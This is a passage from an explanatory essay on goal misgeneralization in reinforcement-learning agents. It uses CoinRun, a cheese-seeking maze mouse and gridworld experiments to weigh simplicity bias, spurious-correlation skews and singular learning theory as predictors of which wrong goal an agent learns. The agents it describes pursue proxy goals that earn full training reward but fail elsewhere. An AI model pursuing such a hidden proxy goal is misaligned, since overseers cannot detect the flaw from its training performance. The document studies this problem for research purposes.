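The first, a geometric skew, concerns classifiers that separate the classes by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that separating more examples by shape takes larger weights, presumably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. It is therefore cheaper to let the background handle the majority and to use shape only for the minority, the cows on sand and camels on grass. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight *w* satisfies

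1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then shifts the classifier's output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had only the required margin of 1. As *r* approaches 1, the upper limit on *w* falls to zero and the background stops affecting the classifier's output.

The second cause, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. Let *p* be the share of examples in which the background matches the label. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the background's weight grows in proportion to 2*p* − 1. Later updates should remove this weight, but they shrink as the classifier improves. After *t* steps, the background's influence relative to shape's is at most of the order of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/ln *t*. Halving this bound requires training for *t*² steps instead of *t*, for example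 a million instead of a thousand. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect in neural networks by copying the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The networks relied more on the spurious feature, even though copying adds no new hard cases.

Within this class of easy tasks, a linear classifier does not rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present. This result is much stronger than a proof that the failure is possible, because it gives measurable conditions under which the failure will and won't happen. Whether the result applies to game-playing agents is less clear.

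The limit for the statistical skew does not cover the original CoinRun levels, which had no minority, because it requires *p* to be below 1 and grows without bound as *p* approaches 1. The geometric reasoning suggests that, at a perfect tie, the classifier should lean towards whichever feature separates the examples with smaller weights. That would break the tie, and someone could measure it before the test. For the critic, it might favour a tall wall over a small coin, though this is a guess until someone measures it. The actor is harder to fit in because "move right" is not a feature of the picture. Its nearest counterpart in a classifier is the constant term that favours one answer whatever the input.

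A reinforcement-learning agent's behavior affects the data it learns from, whereas a classifier sees the same examples whatever it has learned. An agent that runs past coins, for example, stops visiting the places where turning back would earn reward. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning and supervised learning share the same biases is mixed. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents can mistakenly link reward to irrelevant features of what they observe. It also reports signs, including in CoinRun, of the implicit regularization seen in supervised learning, where the training process favors some solutions for reasons other than its stated objective. However, those experiments studied overfitting, not which of two goals an agent learns.

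In *DR3*, however, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that existing theories of this regularization imply a very different result for temporal-difference learning, in which a network learns to predict reward partly from its own later predictions. According to those theories, the regularization then favors degenerate solutions that represent different situations too similarly. The agents they studied, unlike PPO, learn from a fixed store of past experience, so the finding is a reason for caution about the CoinRun critic rather than a prediction about it.

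The dish game gives some indirect support for the statistical skew. Longer training slowly removed the wrong goal at a share of 0.1 per cent and did less at lower shares, which roughly fits slow unlearning. But almost any account would predict that agents learn more slowly from rarer levels.

### Which questions the account answers

Someone in 2021 could have used this account to warn of a possible failure in CoinRun without training an agent. But the same warning applies to training set-ups that happen to produce the intended goal.

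The account is most useful on how much data a repair needs, since the experiments confirm that the share of distinguishing levels matters. But it doesn't predict the required share, which ranged from about 1 to 10 per cent under standard training and changed with how the input represented a dish. The slack ε can't be used to predict it either, because ε depends on how well training turns out, so a designer would have to find the required share by trial.

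Research on spurious correlation and underspecification cannot predict which goal the agent will learn. Nagarajan and colleagues come closest, but their geometric argument distinguishes between features by the size of the weights each requires, which is already a claim about which solution is simpler.

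## Simplicity as the explanation

If several goals fit the training levels equally well, simplicity is an obvious way to predict which one an agent will learn. On this account, the CoinRun agent moved right because moving right is simpler than getting the coin, and nothing in training pushed it to learn anything more complicated. Simplicity can in principle rank the candidate goals, which correlation can't do because it is symmetric. But the account has to specify what is simple, which could be the rule that picks the agent's actions, the feature it detects in the image, or the setting of the network's weights. Defenders of the account have meant different things.

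### Hubinger's two criteria

The idea predates the experiments that moved the coin. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives call for different behavior. Hubinger also suggested changing the network's capacity or inductive biases to see whether it would learn a different proxy.

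Later that year, while proposing a maze experiment, Hubinger hypothesized that models would tend to learn proxies that are easier for them to optimize for, and proxies that are simpler to specify in terms of their input data. Hubinger gave no rule for cases where these two criteria point to different goals, as they do in CoinRun.

### Why a network might prefer simple functions

The mathematical support comes from a result about networks that nobody has trained. Suppose we set all of a network's weights at random. The network then computes some function from inputs to outputs, and we can ask how often each function turns up. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

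*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability of getting the function *f*, and *K*(*f*) is its complexity, an estimate of the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and on how one estimates complexity, but not on *f*.

If two functions differ in complexity by 10 bits and *a* is 1, the upper bound on the simpler function's probability is 2^10, or 1,024, times higher. If both are about as likely as their bounds allow, the simpler one is about 1,000 times more likely. If *a* is 0.5, the factor is only 32. A particular simple function could still be rare, because the bound sets only a maximum, but related results show that a randomly drawn function will usually have a probability close to its bound.

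Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 possible functions of this kind. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and measured each function's complexity by compressing the list of its 128 outputs. Every function that came up often was easy to compress, and they estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The simplest functions by this measure give the same answer whatever the input, roughly as an agent does if it always presses right.

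To extend this from random networks to trained ones, suppose that training picks among the functions that fit the training data, each in proportion to how often random weights produce it. If two functions both fit perfectly, their relative odds are the same after training as before, so the simpler one would be favored. This would apply to CoinRun, where the intended goal and the learned one both fit the training levels perfectly.

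A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applies a similar idea to learned goals. It summarizes a discussion in which Stefan and Julian argue that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters and leaves the rest free to vary. With three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of possible networks, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training should be more likely to reach the simpler goal's surface.

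For CoinRun, Stefan and Julian judge "go to the end of the level" to be simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". That is surely right, since adding a second task to a goal can hardly make it simpler. The important rival is "pick up the coin" alone, which also earned full reward in training. It is much less obvious whether that goal needs more parameters than "go to the end of the level".

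### From the likeliest function to the likeliest goal

Even if the bound carries over to trained networks, they won't necessarily learn the simplest goal. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out that the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. With *a* equal to 1, a function that is 10 bits more complex is about 1,000 times less likely, but there are about 1,000 times as many functions at that level. The two effects cancel, and in the networks they studied, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity.

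So the bound supports a claim about two particular functions, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a network will end up with something simple. This matters because many policies can pursue the same goal. Policies that reach the coin differ in when they jump and how they wait for enemies, and the probability of learning the goal is the sum of all their probabilities. Stefan and Julian acknowledge this gap in a footnote. They expect simple goals to allow simple policies and complex goals to require complex ones.

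The strength of the bias towards simple functions also varies between networks. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network whose bias they could weaken by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But there are so many complex functions that the network usually learned one anyway, and it did much worse on new inputs when the correct function was simple.

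*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on findings that trace networks' preference for simplicity to the ReLU, a common network component that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. The researchers trained replacements for the ReLU to suit particular tasks. For classifying images, the best replacements were nearly identical to standard components. In some cases where networks had relied on misleading shortcuts, replacements that favoured more complex functions did better. Hubinger's suggestion to change the inductive biases is therefore practical. If a CoinRun agent with such a replacement went for the coin, that would be real evidence that the original agent had learned to move right because doing so was simpler.

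### Three meanings of "simple" in CoinRun

In the first meaning, the simplest goal is the one that can be achieved with the shortest rule for choosing actions. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is about as short as a useful rule for the game can be. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) describes two ways to measure this kind of simplicity. One is the mutual information between states and actions, which is how many bits the agent's situation reveals about what it will do. The other is the entropy of the action sequence, which is how unpredictable the sequence is.

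If we ignore jumps, an agent can only go left or right. An agent that always goes right has zero mutual information between its situation and its actions, because its actions don't depend on its situation. If a coin-seeking agent on levels with displaced coins goes right in 90 per cent of frames and turns back in the other 10 per cent, depending entirely on where the coin is, its mutual information is about 0.47 bits per step. Always going right is therefore simpler by this measure.

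But that calculation uses levels with displaced coins. On the training levels the coin is always to the right, so the coin-seeking agent never turns back and also scores zero. The measure can distinguish the two goals only if someone chooses which unfamiliar levels to include, and anyone who thought to include displaced coins would already suspect the problem.

Under the second meaning, a goal is simple if it is easy to specify in terms of the input, which is Hubinger's criterion. The input here is the picture. A few filters can detect the coin, a small yellow object, but the picture doesn't show how far right the agent has travelled, because the view scrolls with the agent. Read this way, the criterion favours the coin, which the agent ignored. A defender could reply that moving right is simpler still because it needs no feature. That reading fits what the agent did, but it is then unclear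 what result would have counted against it.

In the third meaning, a goal is simpler if it fixes fewer parameters. Moving right may require little more than a constant preference for certain buttons, whereas seeking the coin requires a coin detector and connections from it to the actions. Moving right therefore seems simpler, but that depends on what the network already contains. The actor shares its base with the critic, so it can use features learned for the critic, and the published CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues examined had a feature that responded to coins. If the detector already exists, the actor needs only the connections, and the difference between the two goals could be small.

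Stefan and Julian did not count parameters for either goal, but they suggested two experiments that they had no time to run. The first was to disturb a trained network slightly, retrain it a few hundred times, and measure how many dimensions the resulting solutions fill. The second was to randomize some of the network's units, on the theory that a complex goal relies on more of them and should break more easily.

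Under the first meaning, the simplest goal is moving right. Under the second it is most naturally the coin, and under the third it is probably moving right, though confirming that would take a measurement. Koch and colleagues used the first meaning in 2021, when they called the CoinRun goal an "action space proxy". They also noted that nobody could have identified it from a simple feature of the input. But they chose this meaning after seeing the results, and if the agent had gone for the coin, simplicity in the picture would have explained that equally well.

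They gave the same explanation for the mouse that ran to the top right corner of its maze, but the explanation fits that case less well. Every maze is different, so reaching the corner takes a new series of turns each time, and the rule for reaching it is no shorter than the rule for reaching the cheese. By 2022, Langosco and colleagues had dropped the label and called the CoinRun actor's goal a directional proxy and the mouse's goal a location proxy. They expected agents to prefer proxies with simpler features and cited Valle Pérez and colleagues in support, although the bound concerns the complexity of a whole function, not of the features it uses.

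The idea does better than these disagreements suggest if we apply it to whole functions. A constant preference for moving right was the simplest function that fit the actor's task, but no constant could do the critic's job of estimating future reward. The same principle therefore gives different predictions for the actor and the critic, which matches the permeable-wall experiment. Someone who had applied it consistently in 2021 could have predicted that the actor would move right regardless of the wall. It is less helpful in explaining why the critic's estimates followed the wall rather than the coin. The wall is larger but the coin is more distinctive, so either could count as the simpler feature to follow.

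### Simple goals that need complicated policies

In two of the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the intended goal is easy to state but hard to carry out. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but destroys the next monster that touches the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

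The researchers trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on episodes of 200 steps. These agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, so they ate fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

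Stefan and Julian see this as a preference for the simpler of two goals, "collect shields and apples" over "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". That seems to explain the direction of the error. But Shah and colleagues place the agents in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. If simplicity alone had determined the goal, the agents should have always preferred shields.

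The intended goal, "eat apples and avoid monsters", is also as short as the goal the agents seemed to pursue. But its policy is complicated, because it has to take account of whether any monsters are left. This is a counterexample to the expectation that simple goals allow simple policies. To rank the goals correctly, one has to measure the complexity of the behaviour rather than the length of the description.

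In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing. Shah and colleagues' formula puts the chance of a new tree at about 29 per cent when nine remain, 9 per cent when one remains, and one in a million when there are none. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce. The environment never resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts.

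At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid usually stayed full. As it improved, it chopped trees regardless of how many were left, and wiped them out in most copies of the environment. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave trees alone when only one to three remained, and the forests recovered. By the end it showed almost no interest in trees when there were six or fewer and strong interest when there were seven or more. When the researchers removed the tiny chance of regrowth on bare ground, the agent never recovered from the deforestation.

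Stefan and Julian take this as evidence that agents learn simple behaviour first, and describe the result as reproducible across 256 instances. But the instances were copies of the environment in which a single policy acted, so they amount to one training run. The result still seems reproducible, because Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other random seeds.

Tree Gridworld is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. Until the agent was good at chopping, it almost never saw a grid with few trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Any learner would therefore have started with indiscriminate chopping, whether or not it favored simple policies. Once sustainable chopping brought more reward, the agent learned it despite its complexity. In CoinRun the more complicated policy never brought more reward than the simpler one, so Tree Gridworld can't show which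 of two equally rewarded goals an agent will keep.

### Whether the order of learning matters more

A reader of the forum post objected that it might be better to think about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, energetics determines which product of a reaction is most stable, and kinetics determines which one forms fastest. A reaction can stop at the fastest-forming product even when another is more stable. By analogy, an agent might learn whichever behaviour is reinforced most strongly early in training, and then face no pressure to change it, even if another solution is simpler or fills more of the parameter space. In CoinRun, for instance, a successful run would reinforce pressing right in nearly every frame, while the coin was in view for only the last few.

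The post records no reply, but the work on random networks suggests one. If training finds each solution about as often as random sampling would, the path training takes has little effect on which solution it finds. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training their small network on 118 of its 128 possible inputs and counting how often it learned each function. The frequencies were close to their estimates for random sampling, with some scatter. Mingard and colleagues used the random-network probabilities to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks would learn, and the predictions matched well for several tasks and training set sizes.

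This reply works for small classifiers but is much less secure for game-playing agents. Ordinary training often failed on the small network's task, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used two variants of that training method. The agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a narrower spread of weights, and in larger networks the trained weights were spread much more narrowly than they had assumed. They acknowledge that training may have biases of its own. Both studies also used fixed sets of examples, whereas an agent's early behavior affects which examples it learns from later.

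A second reply is that order and simplicity may not be rivals. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data. The length of a description has two parts:

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 bits of corrections per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and needs no corrections. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total up to 20,000 examples, so the learner should start with the shortcut and switch to the intended rule after that.

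To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, a colour that often went with the right answer, and a watermark that was informative but required the network to memorize many patterns. As the researchers added data, the networks switched from one clue to another in the order the theory predicted. More data could hurt as well as help, because a network with enough data would start to rely on the watermark.

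In CoinRun, if the coin is always at the end, both goals fit perfectly, so *D* is zero for both and the simpler one remains the better choice however long training lasts. If some coins are displaced, *D* is above zero for the goal that ignores them, and with enough data, seeking the coin becomes the better choice. Since *D* should be roughly proportional to the share of displaced coins, halving that share should double the data needed. This prediction is testable and more specific than saying that rarer levels take longer to learn from. But this theory, too, is about classifiers, so it may not hold for a game-playing agent.

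The theory also shows how to avoid a circular definition of simplicity. Marty and colleagues measure *L* relative to a particular learner by adding up how badly it predicts each new example as it learns. A rule counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from little data. Researchers can measure that separately for each candidate rule before running the test.

### Measuring simplicity in reinforcement learning

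Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, remark that researchers have studied the bias towards simplicity much less in reinforcement learning. They trained agents in an open grid where the cheese was often in the top left corner but more often at a random spot. A typical agent first moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its complexity, as estimated by the local learning coefficient, rose sharply at each change. This agent first learned a rule over actions that ignored the picture, much like the CoinRun actor's.

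Other recent work imposes simplicity instead of looking for it. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes agents for letting their actions depend on the state, and finds that a heavier penalty produces simpler policies that receive less reward in the tasks it studies. This result doesn't show what an agent trained without the penalty would prefer.

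Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable measure of simplicity "remains elusive", and propose one. They approximate a network's behaviour along paths between data points with polynomials, and count the network as simpler if lower-degree polynomials are enough. Their measure predicted how well networks would do on new data across several tasks, and rewarding simplicity by this measure also improved results in reinforcement learning.

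With a measure like this, researchers could use the account to predict in advance which goal a CoinRun agent will learn. They could train some agents to seek coins in random places and others to run to the end past scattered coins, compute the measure for both groups, and predict that an agent trained on the ambiguous levels will learn the goal with the lower score.

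## Simplicity measured by the geometry of parameter space

Singular learning theory offers a more exact version of the idea that simple goals fix fewer parameters. It measures how precisely a network's weights must be set for the network to keep performing as it does, and relates this to the solutions an ideal learner would favour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in general, and others have since applied it to neural networks.

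### Many settings, one behaviour

Different settings of a network's weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. If a unit passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out won't change the output. An agent that presses "right" whatever it sees doesn't use the filters that process the picture, so those filters can vary a great deal. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model singular, roughly, if its parameters can be changed in many such ways without changing the function it computes.

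The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures this freedom around one particular solution. Start from weights at which the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is at a local minimum. Then allow the loss to rise by a small amount ε, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings that stay within the allowance. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two weights. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the permitted settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, either weight can move a long way if the other stays near zero. The area then shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4, and halving ε removes about 16 per cent of the area. λ is also the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

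If *k* weights each matter separately and the rest have no effect, λ is *k*/2. In an ordinary statistical model all *d* parameters matter, so λ is *d*/2 for every solution and can't be used to distinguish them. In neural networks, λ can vary between solutions and be far below *d*/2. The agents that Elliott and colleagues trained to find cheese have roughly 200,000 weights, but their estimated λ averaged between 28 and 329, depending on the stage of training.

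### How a Bayesian learner trades error against complexity

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on a single setting of the weights. It begins with a prior, which spreads probability over all settings, and lowers the probability of each one according to its loss on the data. After *n* observations, it has multiplied the probability of a setting with average loss *L* by e^(−*nL*). Around any given solution, settings whose loss is higher by much more than 1/*n* have lost almost all their probability. The surviving settings fill a volume of about *V*(1/*n*), which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Combining the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the region around the solution:

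*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term grows in proportion to *n*, and the second grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A simple solution can therefore be more probable when data are scarce, but one with a lower loss eventually becomes more probable as data accumulate, as in the compression theory of Marty and colleagues. The switch can be abrupt, because a difference of 10 in free energy changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

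Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using a network small enough for them to work out λ by hand. The network uses 18 parameters to compress six inputs into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Its main solutions are regular polygons, with one corner for each input that the network represents. The hexagon represents all six. Rotating it doesn't change the output, so only 17 directions in parameter space matter, and λ is half that, 8.5. The pentagon ignores one input, so two weights and a bias no longer matter either. This lowers λ to 7 but raises the loss from 0.048 to 0.069.

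When the researchers sampled from the Bayesian posterior, they saw the main switch they had predicted from these values. Ordinary gradient training also moved from solutions with high loss and low λ to solutions with low loss and high λ. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a Bayesian switch underlies each such jump in training. In *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used λ to divide a language model's training into discrete stages, so the measure is useful well beyond tiny networks.

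### Regret in place of loss

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this scheme directly. A reward is not the probability of an observation, and the agent's own policy affects what it observes. Elliott and colleagues handle the first difficulty by treating regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, as a cost, and making a policy's probability fall exponentially with that cost. To handle the second, they treat each episode as one observation and reweight it. If a candidate policy would have been twice as likely to produce an episode as the policy that actually produced it, the episode counts double in estimating the candidate's regret. They prove that, under certain conditions, the free energy becomes

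*F* ≈ *nG* + λ log *n*

where *G* is the regret and *n* the number of episodes.

Suppose a proxy policy has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 20, while the intended policy has a regret of 0 and a λ of 60. After 5,000 episodes, the proxy's free energy is about 270 and the intended policy's is about 511, so nearly all the probability is on the proxy. After 50,000 episodes, the figures are about 1,216 and 649, and the intended policy has won. The two are equal when

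*n*/log *n* = (60 − 20)/0.02 = 2,000

which gives an *n* of about 19,800. If distinguishing levels were half as common, the proxy's regret would be 0.01 and the crossover would come at about 42,600 episodes, slightly more than twice as many.

If no training level distinguishes the two policies, both have zero regret and the simpler one is ahead at every *n*. Its odds grow as *n*^40, so more training strengthens the preference. This was true of CoinRun when the coin was always at the end. The theory goes further than the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues on rare distinguishing levels, which shows only that training can end with the proxy.

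The arithmetic oversimplifies the case of zero regret, because λ depends on the training levels as well as the weights. If no level tests whether an agent will turn back for a coin, weight changes that destroy this ability add no regret, so the ability doesn't add to λ. A coin-seeking network could still have the higher λ if its ordinary progress to the right depended on a working coin detector. But one can't assume that values of λ measured on levels where the two goals conflict also hold on levels where they coincide.

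The proof also requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. Deterministic games meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but most games of chance do not. For a policy with some regret, such as one that pursues a proxy goal when levels that distinguish it from the true goal are rare, the theorem needs a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which someone would have to check in each case. The formula also leaves out the prior, which can delay or prevent a switch.

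### The order in which the mouse learned

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on the agent already described, a mouse looking for cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The game is a simplified version of the corner game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In the main runs, they put the cheese in the corner in 40 per cent of episodes (a figure caption gives about a third) and in a random square in the rest. They discounted the reward by 2 per cent per step, so shorter paths earned more. They trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and, in this version, has no critic.

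They predicted that during training, regret would stay on plateaus and then drop suddenly, and that λ would rise at each drop. Both predictions were right. The estimates of λ, averaged over 25 runs, were as follows.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
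| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

A statistical test rejected a straight-line relation between λ and regret, so λ does not appear to be just regret measured on another scale. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the steps, since it grew steadily throughout training.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) later estimated λ separately for each layer. In the first stage, most of λ came from the network's last two layers. This makes sense for a policy that ignores the picture, because the filters could change without affecting the policy. When the mouse began to respond to its position, the filters' share of λ rose sharply and soon became the largest.

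The timing of the first switch fits the theory less well. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve set-ups, varying the discount factor γ and the share *a* of episodes with randomly placed cheese. The number of training steps before the mouse began heading for the corner closely followed

−180 + 688*a* + 15/(1 − γ)

with errors of at most about 9 per cent. In the main set-up this gives about 990 steps. A higher γ makes wandering less costly, so the mouse has less reason to improve, and the switch does come later. But the researchers also say that a larger *a* gives the mouse more reason to leave the first stage. The free-energy formula would then put the switch earlier, whereas the fitted equation puts it later. The equation describes the results well, but the researchers did not derive it from λ.

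### Runs that kept going to the corner

When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and kept doing so when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was always placed at random, the mouse had no reason to favour the corner and skipped the first two stages. When training mixed the two kinds of placement, the corner policy was usually temporary, but it could last a long time. In the follow-up study, Elliott and colleagues trained 105 agents in the main set-up for 16,270 steps. Only 35 per cent had reached the cheese-seeking stage by step 5,000, and nine had still not reached it by the end.

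Other agents skipped the corner stage. In 104 runs that differed only in their random seed, with random placement in half of the episodes and γ at 0.99, 25 agents went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese, while 79 passed through the corner policy. Both routes lead from lower to higher λ, so the theory allows either, but it can't predict which one a given agent will take.

Elliott and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "arguably an example" of the trade-off between regret and complexity. They point out that an agent whose training had stopped at step 2,000 would still have headed for the corner, but that agent would also have been visibly bad at its training task. A corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in about 71 per cent of the episodes with random placement, so its regret in the main set-up is roughly 0.37, where a perfect score is a little under 1. The CoinRun agent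 earned nearly full reward in training, so its wrong goal could not be detected from its reward. The runs with the cheese always in the corner are a much closer parallel to CoinRun, but the trade-off plays no part in them because neither the corner-seeking policy nor the cheese-seeking policy has any regret.

### What a forecast of the goal would need

The experiment confirmed the theory's prediction about the order of learning. Regret could have dropped without any rise in λ, which would have counted against the theory. But the researchers identified the three policies by watching what trained agents did, not by deriving them from the theory.

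To predict a particular wrong goal, someone would have to list the candidate policies and find the regret and λ of each on the training levels. Regret is easier to find, at least in a small grid, where one can calculate it for any fully specified policy. Finding λ is much harder. Chen and colleagues derived it in advance for their 18-parameter network, but nobody appears to have done so for the rival goals of a reinforcement-learning agent. The usual estimator starts from a trained network. It repeatedly disturbs the weights while pulling them back towards the solution, and measures how much the loss or regret rises on average. A small rise means a low λ. For the mouse, one such estimate took about five hours of processor time, compared with three hours for a full training run.

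A forecaster could still use the estimator without looking at the agent in question. They could train some agents to seek the corner and others to seek the cheese, using levels that make each goal unambiguous, and then estimate λ for both on levels where the cheese is always in the corner. Elliott and colleagues came close to this when they took agents trained with mixed placement and estimated λ using only the levels with the cheese in the corner, where both policies have zero regret. The estimates often spiked or changed slope when an agent switched from one policy to the other, even though its regret on those levels stayed the same. This suggests that λ can differ between policies that earn the same reward. However, these estimates varied much more than the ordinary ones, within and between runs, and the researchers did not use them to rank the two policies.

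A goal also has no single λ, because λ is a property of a particular setting of the weights. During the cheese-seeking stage, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but λ gradually declined as training led to simpler ways of producing it. In one run of the follow-up study, λ was 475 at the start of this stage and well below that by the end. A fair comparison between goals would presumably use the simplest network that pursues each, and finding that network may take a lot of training.

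In the published results, the mouse's first policy, which ignored the picture much as "move right" does in CoinRun, had a λ less than a quarter of the corner policy's. Anyone who had known these figures in 2021 might reasonably have guessed that a CoinRun agent would learn to pursue a direction rather than a wall or a coin. The guess would have relied on analogy, since a CoinRun agent also has to time its jumps. The mouse had no critic, so its results can't explain why the CoinRun critic's estimates followed the wall. Brown and Young do forecast which object an agent will choose, but they fit values to features and use no measure of complexity.

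### How gradient descent departs from the ideal

A Bayesian learner weighs every region of parameter space at once, whereas gradient descent starts from one random setting and changes it in small steps. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out the exact relationship between the two, and they use the Bayesian theory only to generate predictions to test.

In their own experiment, the cheese-seeking policy has a λ about 203 higher than the corner policy and a regret about 0.37 lower. If *n* were the number of episodes, the crossover would come after about 4,600 episodes. The algorithm played 9,600 episodes in parallel for every training step, so a Bayesian learner would have switched to the cheese-seeking policy within the first batch. But at step 5,000, after 48 million episodes, most of the agents in the follow-up study still had not switched. The theory has an adjustable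 factor that multiplies *n*, and a small enough value could account for the discrepancy. Until someone can derive that value from the training set-up, no one can use the formula to predict when an agent will switch.

Training settings that don't appear in the formula also affect λ. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) led to solutions with lower λ, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most cases. Two CoinRun training runs with identical levels but different settings could therefore differ in how strongly they favour simple solutions.

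A Bayesian posterior of this kind does not depend on the order of the data, because it adds up the evidence from all the episodes. Order can matter in gradient training, however. When Brown and Young trained agents in two stages on two target objects that shared a colour or shape, swapping the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences.

The initial weights matter too. In the follow-up study, Elliott and colleagues trained 101 agents with the cheese always at a random square, so that no direction was special. Early in the cheese-seeking stage, about 79 per cent of the networks handled one or two directions more simply than the others. These directions varied from run to run and depended mainly on the initial weights. The agents all sought the cheese, so they differed in how they sought it, not in their goals. But the result shows that random initial weights can determine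 which solution an agent learns when several are equally good and, by symmetry, equally complex.

The strongest evidence that the route matters comes from an experiment on the mouse's starting positions. Elliott and colleagues calculated how the complexity of each layer would change if a given starting position became more common. Even in the first stage, a small group of positions stood out, in which the cheese was one square from the top left corner and the mouse was on the adjoining wall. A mouse that runs along the wall into the corner ends up beside the cheese, so a single stray move can earn the reward. The researchers suspected that these positions help agents move on from the corner policy, and they tested this by removing the positions from training.

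Only 67 per cent of the agents then reached the cheese-seeking stage, compared with 91 per cent in ordinary training and 89 per cent when the researchers removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner. This confirmed a prediction made from the geometry of the network while the mouse was still ignoring the cheese. The result is also hard to reconcile with a purely Bayesian account, because the group contains only about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions, and removing it hardly changes the regret of either policy. Yet those few positions made it much easier for gradient descent to get from one policy to the other.

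## Feature salience and the choice between colour and shape

How training proceeds depends partly on what a network can pick out of its input early on, so we might also predict a wrong goal by finding the feature that the network can extract most easily. On this account, a network relies on that feature even when a harder one predicts reward as well or better. People often call easy features "salient", but that word describes human vision, whereas these agents receive three 64-by-64 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

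The natural test case is the maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem. The choice seems to be between colour and shape, and colour looks like the easier of the two.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

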